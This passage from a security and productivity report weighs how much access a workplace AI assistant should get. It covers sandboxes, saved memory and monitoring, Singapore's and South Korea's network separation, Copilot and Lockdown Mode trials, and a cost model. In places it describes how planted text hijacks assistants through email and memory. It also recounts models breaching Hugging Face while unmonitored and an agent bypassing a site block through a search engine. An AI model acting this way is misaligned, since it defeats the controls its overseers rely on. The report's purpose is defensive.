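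With the median cost at $168, companies can no longer safely assume that nobody will bother to look for weaknesses in old internal systems. The accounts assistant's sandbox should therefore connect only to the parts of the finance system the assistant uses, so that it can't explore the rest of the internal network. A time limit would also help. The fastest run took more than five hours, so an attack of that length couldn't finish in a ten-minute session unless the assistant could save its progress and continue later.

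### Memory that outlasts the sandbox

Deleting a sandbox after each task does not remove a compromise if the assistant's memory survives. The attack on ChatGPT's Mac app persisted through saved memory in this way, and Anthropic warns that assistants are carrying more and more material from one session to the next. This material includes saved memories, project instruction files, shared folders and the stored state of scheduled assistants. Text planted in any of these reaches the model every time the assistant starts.

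In the accounts office, a planted email might lead the assistant to save a note that a certain supplier's invoices never need an order number. The note could affect invoice matching for months after someone deleted the email. This would not look like an attack, because the assistant would be reading its own notes.

Information can seem more trustworthy after passing between assistants. If one assistant summarises a stranger's web page and another treats the summary as internal information, the second assistant is trusting the stranger's text even though no one has checked it.

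The safest remedy is to save nothing. Anthropic does this for the code Claude runs on Anthropic's servers. Each session starts with a new file system, so the user has no lasting workspace. A company that does save text can check it automatically at the start of each session. Anthropic expects such checks to become more common, though they will miss some attacks. A company can also treat the assistant's notes as untrusted input, or keep the few facts it needs, such as which suppliers are exempt from order numbers, in a table that only employees can change.

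### Activity the company can't see

Companies use *endpoint detection* software to watch for intrusions. It can detect that Cowork's virtual machine is running, but not what the programs inside are doing. The event logs that Anthropic provides afterwards may show a leak only as a successful, authorised request.

The OpenAI incident suggests that live monitoring can give early warning of a breach. OpenAI normally used automatic monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models, but not during these tests. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face's systems.

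Monitoring at the virtual machine's boundary is harder to tamper with than detection software inside it, which anything that gained full control of the machine might disable. Anthropic routes the tool calls of Claude Code and Cowork through proxies that can inspect results before the model reads them. Boundary monitoring can't show what happens inside the machine, but the accounts assistant can harm the company only through what crosses the boundary, such as a message, a changed file or an entry in the finance system.

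## What did cutting employees off from the internet cost in earlier cases?

Some employers kept work computers off the internet long before they had AI assistants. This practice, called *network separation*, can be done physically or by software. Singapore imposed it on its public service and South Korea on its financial firms. Singapore has since given many employees filtered internet access, and South Korea is dismantling its rules.

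### Singapore disconnects its public service

In June 2016, *Singapore public servants' computers to have no Internet access next year* (Tham, 2016) reported that the government would disconnect all of the public service's work computers, about 100,000, from the internet starting in May 2017. Even banks rarely imposed such broad restrictions. The government wanted to prevent leaks from work email and shared documents. Staff could still browse on their own phones and tablets, which had no access to government email, and people who needed the web for work got dedicated terminals. GovInsider's *No, internet isn't blocked, says Singapore Government* adds that officials could request a second device for browsing, without access to email or citizens' data.

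The policy kept private data on one machine and the open web on another, but staff still had to move information between them. Early reports conflicted on whether they could forward work emails to private accounts. Tham understood that they could, while Out-Law noted that the agency in charge had told the BBC they could not.

In Rice Media's *What is Life at Work Without the Internet?*, civil servants described their routines almost a year after the change. One man's department at the tourism board had two internet terminals for 20 people, and he walked to one several times a day to download attachments from outside partners. Another emailed himself spreadsheet formulas he found online. He often used mobile data on his own phone, sometimes at extra cost, because it was quicker than waiting for a shared laptop. A third, whose department had separated its networks years earlier, wished for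 something more convenient but thought a leak of classified information would be far worse than the inconvenience.

A few anonymous interviews can't show how typical these complaints were, but the government's own technology agency, GovTech, later agreed with the main one. Its *Secure Internet Surfing* calls separation a "last-resort measure" that "impeded productivity", though it doesn't quantify the loss.

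### The hospitals that stayed online

Singapore's public hospitals did not cut staff computers off from the internet in 2017. Mothership's *SingHealth cyber attack COI* (2018) explains that the healthcare sector had told IHiS, the agency that ran the hospitals' computer systems, that staff needed the internet for daily work. IHiS chose a remote browser instead, which would let staff use the web without connecting their computers to it directly. Technical problems delayed the project until 2019.

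In June 2018, attackers stole the details of about 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, a public healthcare group in Singapore, and repeatedly targeted the prime minister's records. The next month, the government disconnected staff computers throughout public healthcare from the internet. CGTN's *Singapore disconnects healthcare computers from the Internet after cyberattack* (2018) reported that the deputy prime minister said the government "could, and should" have done so earlier and that separation would have disrupted the attack.

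The official inquiry found that the hospitals could have limited or even stopped the theft in several other ways. According to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government's response to the report of the COI* (2019), certain staff failed to act on clear signs of an attack, and IHiS could have fixed many of the technical weaknesses beforehand, including poor passwords and badly secured servers. Fixing them would have interrupted far less of the hospitals' work than disconnecting every computer from the internet.

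Cutting off internet access disrupted work at SingHealth's hospitals immediately. Human Resources Online's *How staff’s work processes are affected by the SingHealth hack* describes staff using a shared workstation to check patients' insurance on admission. Families had to register deaths at police stations because the hospitals could no longer register them. Doctors told the newspaper TODAY that internet separation had significantly disrupted their routine work, according to RSIS's *Doctors, Medical Workers Facing Brunt of Disruption Following Internet Separation* (2018).

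Six months later, Singapore's health minister gave parliament a fuller account in the *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack* (2019). Internet separation had caused problems in emergency care, prescribing, appointment booking and research. The most serious example concerned suspected strokes, which need a quick diagnosis. Some hospitals had no neurologists, so they consulted the National Neuroscience Institute by internet video call. Separation interfered with the video software, and the health service had to provide a dedicated line.

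The minister gave no measurements of lost time or output, and an average might have been misleading anyway. A small average loss, such as five minutes of an eight-hour day (about 1%), could include many clerks who lost almost nothing and a few doctors who couldn't reach a specialist.

### A filtered way back online

The minister proposed to divide healthcare staff by what their jobs required:

| Kind of job | Internet access |
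|---|---|
| Some administrative work that doesn't need the web | None |
| Most jobs | On a separate device |
| Jobs that combine outside information with internal records | Through a "virtual browser" on the work computer |

The minister's example of the third group was a clinician who looks up an unfamiliar drug or toxin and urgently compares the information with a patient's record. The virtual browser opens each web page on a closely monitored server and sends the clinician only a picture of it. He compared this to opening a letter in a decontamination room and passing on a photograph of it.

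A pilot began with staff such as pharmacists and emergency doctors. OpenGov Asia later reported that the virtual browser had reached more than 75% of the sector's 60,000 employees and that IHiS expected nearly all of them to have it by the end of that year. Many more employees got both networks on one machine than the minister had planned; he had expected most to manage with a second device. Work computers remained cut off from the internet except through the virtual browser and in certain secure wireless zones.

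GovTech built a similar service for civil servants. It loads web pages in isolated containers and filters out malware. It also cleans downloaded files so that only safe content reaches the work computer. Staff can open links directly from emails again, although they may first have to ask for a site to be added to an allowlist.

### South Korea's rules for finance

South Korea introduced its network separation rules after a 2013 cyberattack paralysed computers at several banks and broadcasters (Park, 2026, *Fighting AI with AI*). Financial firms had to physically separate their internet-connected networks from the internal systems that handled customer and transaction data, according to The Investor.

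Network separation rules meant that firms had to buy separate hardware for each network. An opinion column in The Asia Business Daily, *Fintech Network Separation Regulations and the Principle of Technological Neutrality*, complained that this made developers reluctant to work in finance. *A Study On Operation for DevOps Using Zero Trust* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2024) also reports lower productivity among financial technology firms. In January 2023, regulators began exempting research and development in the cloud, but firms could still break the rule by moving the finished software onto their live systems.

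The rules blocked language models only incidentally, because most generative AI services run in the cloud, which the internal network couldn't reach. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Introduces Roadmap to Make Improvements to Network Separation in Financial Industry* (2024) acknowledged this problem and a similar one with cloud software, which firms could use only for certain office functions such as personnel and document management. The regulator began granting exemptions through its *regulatory sandbox*, a scheme for testing new services under relaxed rules that is unrelated to software sandboxing. Firms submitted 141 applications to use generative AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Commission Designates First Innovative Service Based on Generative AI*.

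By January 2026, 32 firms had received permission to run 85 cloud programs in this way, and the regulator proposed a permanent exemption. The Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rule to be Eased in Financial Industry* (2026) lists the safeguards that would replace separation:

- The Financial Security Institute, a specialist body for the industry, screens each program in advance.
- The firm secures the computers and phones that connect to it.
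- The firm monitors and controls how important information enters the program and where it goes.
- The firm prevents unnecessary sharing inside the program and blocks unauthorised internet services.
- The firm encrypts the network on which the program runs.
- The firm checks its compliance every six months and reports to its chief information security officer.

The exemption took effect on 20 April. According to the Financial Services Commission's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026), it excludes customers' identifying details and credit information, and firms need separate approval even for data they have stripped of names. The regulator had started to restrict particular kinds of data instead of treating every connection as equally dangerous.

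### An exemption that few firms wanted

Once models could find and exploit software flaws, firms had another argument against the network separation rules, because the rules also kept them from using such models for defence. In May 2026, the Financial Services Commission invited 49 large firms to apply for one-year exemptions to use AI for security (*Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector*, 2026). In the first trials, models examined millions of lines of source code within hours, according to 도's *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대* (2026).

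Only 20 of the 49 firms applied. A lawmaker said firms hesitated to pay for systems they might soon have to switch off, because the exemptions lasted one year with no provision for renewal (도, 2026, *이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"⋯망분리 완화 추진*). A temporary exception can therefore leave much of a restriction's burden in place. For the second round, the regulator widened eligibility to 75 firms and offered 15 places (*Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies*, 2026).

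Park reports that 37 financial companies then suffered 40 security incidents between 30 September and 3 November, exposing more than 473,000 records. The rules were still in force, but this doesn't prove that they were useless. The regulator's chairman had pointed to weaknesses in public web pages and servers, which a bank has to connect to the internet whatever it does with its internal network. Intruders might have got further without the rules.

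On 5 November the chairman announced a plan to lift the rules altogether. *걸어잠갔던 '금융권 망(網)' 전면 풀린다* (손, 2026) reports that a task force will consider the liability of chief executives, protection based on the importance of the data, and *zero trust*, the principle of verifying every request even when it comes from inside the network. The task force is due to finish its plan by the end of March 2027, and the best-prepared firms will move first. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor of information security at Dongguk University, told Park that he would prefer to keep separation but vary its strictness with the sensitivity of the system.

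On 1 December the regulator also announced trials of AI agents that carry out financial transactions for customers. According to *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질* (도, 2026), the regulator plans common standards for an agent's identity, the authority its user has delegated to it, and the record of what it did. These standards concern permissions, which did not have to be defined to separate the networks.

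### How much trouble employees will accept

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) reports interviews with 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't comply with security rules. Their decisions depended largely on the personal burden of complying and the benefit they expected from it. Employees have a limited tolerance for inconvenient rules, which the paper calls a compliance budget, and they become less likely to comply once they have used it up. The researchers conclude that employers should use this budget on the rules that matter most.

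Seventeen interviews can suggest this explanation but can't show where the limit lies. *Comply or die is dead*, which draws on interviews with 126 employees, also supports it, identifying conflict between security and productive work as a main reason employees break the rules.

Some of the Singaporean civil servants' habits fit this account. The government expected them to browse on their phones, so doing that wasn't evasion. But emailing material from an internet device to a work computer partly undid the separation the policy had created. The virtual browser reduced the temptation to do this by making the approved way to use the web the quick way too. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) recommends this approach generally, on the grounds that people are much more likely to act securely when acting insecurely takes more effort.

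Neither set of interviews dealt with unapproved AI tools. OpenAI warns that strict limits may drive employees to less supervised tools, and the interviews support this only by analogy. The analogy is close, since a chatbot is as easy to open on a phone as a web page. The consequences may be worse, though, because a clerk using her own chatbot may send company data out, whereas a civil servant looking up a formula only brings public information in. The company would have trouble measuring how often this happens, because a personal phone on mobile data doesn't appear in its network logs.

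### What carries over to an assistant

Losing a connection usually slowed people down. An accounts clerk whose computer is offline can look up a supplier on her phone and type in what she finds. An assistant that can't read the order records has no second device, so it can't match an invoice to an order unless the clerk fetches the order for it. The same restriction would therefore probably disrupt an assistant's work more than it disrupted the work of Singapore's civil servants. Assistants sometimes find another route, as one did in the ceLLMate tests when it reached a blocked website through a search engine, but a company can't rely on such detours to keep work going because its barriers are meant to prevent them.

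A company could copy the second-device arrangement by using two assistants, one with access to the web and the other with access to the internal files. The clerk would then have to transfer information between them, which is the chore the civil servants complained about and much of what she wanted an assistant to do. She might also copy planted text across without noticing it.

Singapore's filters wouldn't solve that problem. Converting a web page to a picture would remove malicious code and any text hidden from human readers, but the visible words would remain, and a model that can read images can read an instruction in a picture. Similarly, a downloaded file that has been cleaned of malware can still contain a sentence addressed to the assistant. Separation also left email on work computers. Cutting off the web while keeping email removes many of the dangers for a person, but email alone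 is enough to expose an assistant to data theft.

The health ministry's division of jobs is more useful. An assistant that drafts internal reports could work without outside material, and one that researches public websites could work without company files. The accounts assistant is in the same position as the clinicians, because it has to compare what outsiders have written with confidential records.

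## How much usefulness does an assistant lose as its access is cut?

An accounts assistant can do without live web pages on most mornings, but it can't match a single invoice without the order records, so losing them would make it nearly useless to the clerk who uses it. A company therefore has to compare the work each kind of access makes possible with the damage it allows.

### Five levels for the accounts office

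| Level of access | What the assistant can do | Could secrets leave? | Could it make unauthorised changes? | Could a compromise persist or spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No company data | Explain a tax rule, draft a standard reminder letter | Only what the clerk types | No | Through saved memory |
| 2. Files the clerk uploads | Match invoices to a list of orders she exports | The uploaded files, if it can reach the web | No | Through saved memory |
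| 3. Read-only internal search, no live web | Find the order, contract and emails behind an invoice | Yes, through an overlooked route | No | Through saved memory |
| 4. Internal reading and writing, with checks | Record matches, save draft replies | Yes, in a reply the clerk approves | Yes, within the rules | Yes, through records and notes |
| 5. The clerk's full rights, plus the web | Send replies, update supplier records, use suppliers' portals | Yes | Yes | Yes |

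At every level, the clerk might still act on a wrong answer.

Pennsylvania's state government ran a ChatGPT pilot close to the first level. Employees were not allowed to use any sensitive information, including residents' personal details, according to the Governor's Office's *Shapiro Administration and OpenAI Launch First-in-the-Nation Generative AI Pilot for Commonwealth Employees*. A rule like this depends on staff following it, because a chatbot accepts whatever they paste into it.

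At the second level, the clerk decides what the assistant sees. British civil servants, for example, use Redbox to ask questions about documents they upload. It had 2,000 users in February 2025, and its terms told them not to upload information that could identify people (DSIT's *Redbox*). In the accounts office, text planted in one invoice could affect how the assistant handles the others in the same batch. If the assistant has web access, the text might also make it leak those invoices. Microsoft's Copilot Chat can use both the web and uploaded files, but it needs a paid licence to search the company's emails, chats and stored files.

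At the third level, the clerk doesn't need to know which files matter. If a supplier charges more than the order says, the assistant can look for the email in which someone agreed to the increase. An attacker then has far more to steal but fewer ways to get it out. Some ways may remain, as they did in the EchoLeak attack on Copilot.

The fourth level roughly matches the policy described earlier for the accounts office, which lets the assistant record matches and save drafts but never change bank details. Reviewing 40 draft replies at 30 seconds each would take the clerk 20 minutes, which reduces the time the assistant saves her. The fifth level removes that delay but also most of the protection.

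### What Lockdown Mode switches off

Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's optional high-security setting, gives a fairly precise list of what an assistant loses with its outward connections. OpenAI disables or limits these features:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | Effect on the accounts clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, which may be missing or out of date | She has to check a supplier's current details herself |
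| Deep research | Off | No long report on a possible new supplier |
| Agent mode | Off | The assistant can't collect invoices from a portal |
| File downloads | Off, but she can still upload files | She has to download a price list before the assistant can analyse it |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space | No network access | A script can't fetch today's exchange rates |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web | Little |

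On personal and self-serve business accounts, Lockdown Mode also removes ChatGPT's personal finance features and shopping agents. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users*, notes that the lost features support research and automation, so employers may need to decide which work calls for the setting.

An assistant can still match invoices with all of these restrictions in place, provided the clerk uploads the order list or an administrator connects the order records. A buyer who spends the day comparing new suppliers would lose much more. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much time the clerk or the buyer would lose.

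### Limiting what Copilot can search

A company can also narrow internal search instead of removing it. Microsoft 365 customers store shared files on internal sites in SharePoint. With Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*, administrators list up to 100 sites that Copilot and company-wide search may use. They can leave out sites that are open to staff by mistake, such as the budgeting site in Microsoft's example.

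The list can cover more than 100 sites, because a "hub" site can bring in all its associated sites while counting only once towards the limit. Copilot can also still use the employee's own emails, chats and calendar, along with up to 2,000 files that she has worked on, received directly or found on sites she visits often. The accounts assistant can therefore still read the strangers' emails and the finance files the clerk uses every day. The setting limits what an attacker could reach through planted text, but it doesn't stop the assistant from reading that text.

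Microsoft says Copilot then has less information to draw on, so its answers may be less accurate and less complete. The setting also affects ordinary searches by employees who don't use Copilot.

Microsoft is replacing this allowlist with a tool that hides individual sites. An update to Berry's *Restricted SharePoint Search Limits Copilot Results* (2024) reports that companies have been unable to set up the allowlist since 31 July 2026 and that Microsoft will remove it by 31 January 2027. There is no way to migrate, so companies have to choose the sites to hide from scratch. In *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, Microsoft again warns that overusing the new tool can make results inaccurate or incomplete. Hiding a site with more than 500,000 items can take over a week. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it was tightening the tool to keep content from hidden sites out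 of Copilot and search.

Under the old setting, a new site appeared in company-wide search only after someone approved it. New sites now appear by default until someone hides them, which probably makes Copilot more useful but also makes mistakes more likely.

Microsoft gives no figures for the loss of accuracy. Searching less might even help in some cases, since staff in one of the British trials below complained that Copilot returned irrelevant documents because they contained a matching word.

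### What the field trials measured

The best evidence on time saved comes from an experiment that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The firms randomly gave Copilot to half of 7,137 workers (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*). The tool could summarise email threads, draft replies and search the company's work content. The researchers took their measurements from Microsoft's software rather than relying on workers' estimates.

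Workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Those who used it in at least half the weeks because they had been given it saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of their earlier email time. They replied to about as many conversations as before. Time in meetings didn't change, although workers used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people could change how they handled email on their own but needed their colleagues' agreement to shorten meetings.

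The experiment didn't measure the quality of the work or what people did with the extra time. It may also have missed some of the most valuable uses. Most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the study, where they would have had only a 50% chance of getting a licence, according to the companion paper *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025).

British government trials came closer to the third level. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 employees in 12 organisations for three months. Copilot could retrieve anything its user had permission to open, but most of the organisations left its internet access off. The 7,115 people who answered the survey estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, though the experiment had no comparison group.

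The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence. Its headline saving of 19 minutes a day is the average of separate estimates for eight tasks, which ranged from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching. Those estimates add up to 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe. The 19-minute figure is also fragile, because licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and the saving was only 10–12 minutes before the analysts adjusted for people's interest in AI.

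*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers a trial of 1,000 licences at the Department for Business and Trade. Staff with licences reported small time savings on most tasks, but scheduling and generating images took longer with Copilot than without it. The evaluation found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, and colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement.

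| Trial | Data the assistant could use | Time saved per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | Emails, documents and meetings | 16 minutes, on email alone | Random assignment, software records |
| Government Digital Service | Internal data, mostly without the web | 26 minutes | Users' estimates |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Internal data | 19 minutes, averaged over eight tasks | Survey with a comparison group |
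| Pennsylvania | No sensitive information | 95 minutes | Users' estimates |

The last row comes from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration’s Generative AI Pilot for State Workers*. The table shows the largest time savings for the assistants that know the least about the organisation, probably because the groups and questions differed. Estimates like these therefore can't rank the levels of access. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that 136 of about 175 volunteers gave feedback, that nearly half had never used ChatGPT before, and that they did not represent the state's workforce. A similar pilot at North Carolina's treasury produced estimated savings of 30 to more than 60 minutes a day (NC Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025)).

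All of these trials also tested assistants that mostly wrote, searched and summarised. Current models can carry out long tasks by themselves, so the gap in usefulness between an assistant that can only read and one that can act is probably wider now.

### Which tasks needed internal access

What people used an assistant for may be a better guide than how much time they thought they saved. In the Department for Business and Trade's trial, 300 employees kept diaries that recorded 1,424 uses of Copilot. A rough sorting by the least access that each kind of use requires gives:

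| Least access required | Kinds of use | Share of uses |
|---|---|---|
| No company files | Simple questions, brainstorming, checking one's own writing, generating images | 22% |
| Text or files the user supplies | Writing or summarising emails, drafting and editing documents, slides, data analysis, summarising research, reviewing code | 50% |
| A connection to internal systems | Transcribing or summarising meetings, searching for existing information, scheduling | 21% |
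| Unclear | Other | 6% |

On this sorting, nearly three-quarters of uses could have happened at the first two levels. That figure overstates how well those levels would work, because the user would have to find and copy the material each time. Someone who wants a summary of a long email thread may not bother if they have to export it first. The diaries also don't show how valuable each use was. Searching made up only 4% of uses, but finding one forgotten contract could be worth more than a hundred spelling checks.

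Estimates from the Department for Work and Pensions also suggest that internal access adds value, but that much of an office assistant's usefulness doesn't depend on it. Staff saved 17 minutes on checking their own writing, which needs no access to internal files, and 26 minutes on searching for existing information or research.

Civil servants didn't use all the access they had. Several people told the Department for Work and Pensions' interviewers that they were wary of giving Copilot confidential data. The Government Digital Service found that security worries reduced the benefits in a minority of cases. Tighter limits might make such employees more willing to use an assistant, which would offset some of the lost usefulness.

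None of this applies directly to the accounts clerk, whose main daily task is comparing outsiders' invoices with internal records. At the second level she would have to export the order list each morning, which takes a few minutes if the finance system has a suitable report and much longer if it doesn't.

### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have given employees the same assistant with different levels of internal access and compared their output. The Department for Work and Pensions had a licensed Copilot that could search departmental data and a free version that could not, but its evaluation didn't compare the two. All staff received the free version in April 2025, after the surveys had ended.

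Research on assistants that act has also varied something other than permissions. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment with 647 customer service workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI system that handled suitable customer chats, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The experiment tested an assistant working under human checks, as at the fourth level. It can't separate the value of the assistant from the value of any particular permission, because the comparison group had no such assistant.

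A company with a large accounts department could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning clerks to the second, third or fourth level, with the same model and the same work. It would count the invoices each clerk handled correctly per hour, including time spent uploading files, approving actions and fixing mistakes. Auditors who didn't know the clerks' levels would check a sample of the invoices. Security testers would send all three groups messages containing harmless simulated attacks, to measure protection as well as output. The company could also survey clerks anonymously to find out whether those at the stricter levels had turned to unapproved chatbots.

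The trial would need many clerks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* in average output between two levels, at the usual 5% significance threshold, each group needs about

*n = 2 × 7.85 × (σ/δ)²*

clerks, where *σ* is the standard deviation of output between clerks. If *σ* is 25% of average output and the company wants to detect a 5% difference, that comes to about 390 clerks per level. Few accounts departments are that large.

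The trial would need fewer clerks if each one worked at all three levels, in random order, and her output was compared across them. If the difference in a clerk's output between two levels has a standard deviation of 10%, about 32 clerks would be enough. The company would have to clear the assistant's memory at each change and give people time to adjust. Six months at each level would be better than six weeks, because Dillon and colleagues found that workers changed their own habits long before their teams changed how they worked together.

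### When a boundary saves time

Tighter containment doesn't always slow people down. Anthropic found that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, because most actions inside the boundary no longer needed a person's approval.

That figure measures interruptions, and Anthropic doesn't convert it into working time. If, hypothetically, the assistant used to interrupt a programmer 100 times a day and each answer took ten seconds, the sandbox would save 14 minutes a day. The real gain could be larger, because a programmer who doesn't have to answer can leave the assistant running and do something else.

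Anthropic also reports a gain from auto mode, which automatically checks Claude Code's actions. Among its business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more *pull requests*, or proposed sets of code changes (Anthropic). The comparison comes from the vendor, and users chose the mode themselves. Programmers who trust the assistant with long tasks, or who already produce more code, may be more likely to turn it on. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of their quality or size.

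Auto mode is a weaker example of containment than the sandbox because a model decides which actions to allow. The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted it because repeated permission requests were pushing its engineers towards switching the checks off entirely. Without auto mode, they would probably have worked with no checks. About 10% of Gusto's sessions have since included at least one refusal.

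In the accounts office, a fixed rule against changing bank details could bring a similar gain. The clerk could then review the day's matches together at the end of the morning, as long as the company can reverse a wrong match before paying.

### A break-even calculation

A company can compare the levels by subtracting the expected yearly loss from the value of the time saved:

*net value = value of time saved − (successful attacks per year × share exposed × S)*

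*S* is the loss an attacker could cause by stealing or changing everything the clerks can reach, and the share exposed is the part of that loss an attacker could cause at a given level. All the numbers are hypothetical. The office has ten clerks who work 220 days a year and cost $30 an hour, so saving each clerk one minute a day is worth $1,100 a year. As in the earlier example, 250 attacks arrive each year and 0.1% succeed, or 0.25 a year. For simplicity, the attack rate is the same at every level.

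| Level | Minutes saved per clerk per day | Yearly value | Share exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No company data | 10 | $11,000 | 0% |
| 2. Uploaded files | 15 | $16,500 | 0.2% |
| 3. Read-only search | 25 | $27,500 | 2% |
| 4. Reading and writing with checks | 40 | $44,000 | 10% |
| 5. Full rights plus the web | 50 | $55,000 | 100% |

The best level then depends on what the clerks' data and permissions are worth. The highest net value in each column is in bold:

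| Level | *S* = $20,000 | *S* = $400,000 | *S* = $2 million | *S* = $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| 2 | $16,490 | $16,300 | $15,500 | **$14,000** |
| 3 | $27,400 | $25,500 | **$17,500** | $2,500 |
| 4 | $43,500 | **$34,000** | −$6,000 | −$81,000 |
| 5 | **$50,000** | −$45,000 | −$445,000 | −$1,195,000 |

Moving from the fourth level to the fifth adds $11,000 worth of time but exposes the remaining 90% of the possible loss. The two levels break even when 0.25 × 0.9 × *S* = $11,000, or when *S* is about $49,000. Above that, the fourth level is best until *S* reaches $825,000. The third is then best up to about $2.4 million, the second up to $11 million, and the first beyond that.

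These thresholds depend heavily on the attack success rate. With *S* at $400,000, full access would be the best choice at a rate of 0.01%, and uploaded files at 1%. Published rates for a single model differ by more than that, so they aren't enough to determine the best choice.

The best choice also depends on the time saved. If reviewing drafts took 20 of the 40 minutes saved at the fourth level, that level's net value at *S* = $400,000 would fall from $34,000 to $12,000, and read-only search would be the better choice. A company can measure the time saved in its own short trial. The shares exposed are harder to estimate, because they depend on whether the barriers hold and whether anyone has overlooked a route out.

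Averages also don't show how large a single loss can be. At the third level with *S* at $2 million, the expected loss is $10,000 a year, but the company would lose nothing in most years and $40,000 after a successful attack. At the fifth level, one successful attack would cost the full $2 million. A loss that a large firm might survive could force a small one to close, so a small firm should choose a stricter level than the averages suggest.

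### Different levels for different staff

Both sides of the calculation vary from job to job. An employee who researches public websites gains a lot from live browsing and may need no confidential files. A payroll officer handles everyone's salary and bank details but reads few messages from strangers, so read-only search that excludes outside email might suit her. The fourth level is the natural choice for the accounts clerk, unless a wrong entry in her office could do a lot of damage. Singapore's health ministry divided its staff in a similar way when it decided who needed the internet.

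Some products are better than others at letting administrators restrict only certain employees. In company-managed workspaces, OpenAI lets administrators create a Lockdown Mode role and assign it to particular people or groups. The restrictions apply even if an employee has another role that allows the blocked feature. Microsoft's list of searchable sites, by contrast, applies to the whole organisation, although each employee's permissions still limit what she finds.

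People with personal or self-serve business accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. This is convenient for someone who handles confidential files in the morning and plans a trip in the afternoon, but an attacker could email an accounts clerk a plausible reason to turn it off. The department would be safer if only an administrator could change the setting.

Giving assistants different levels of access also requires some separation between them. If a colleague's assistant has full web access and saves its research in a shared folder, the company has to label those files as untrusted input or keep them out of the folders the accounts assistant reads.
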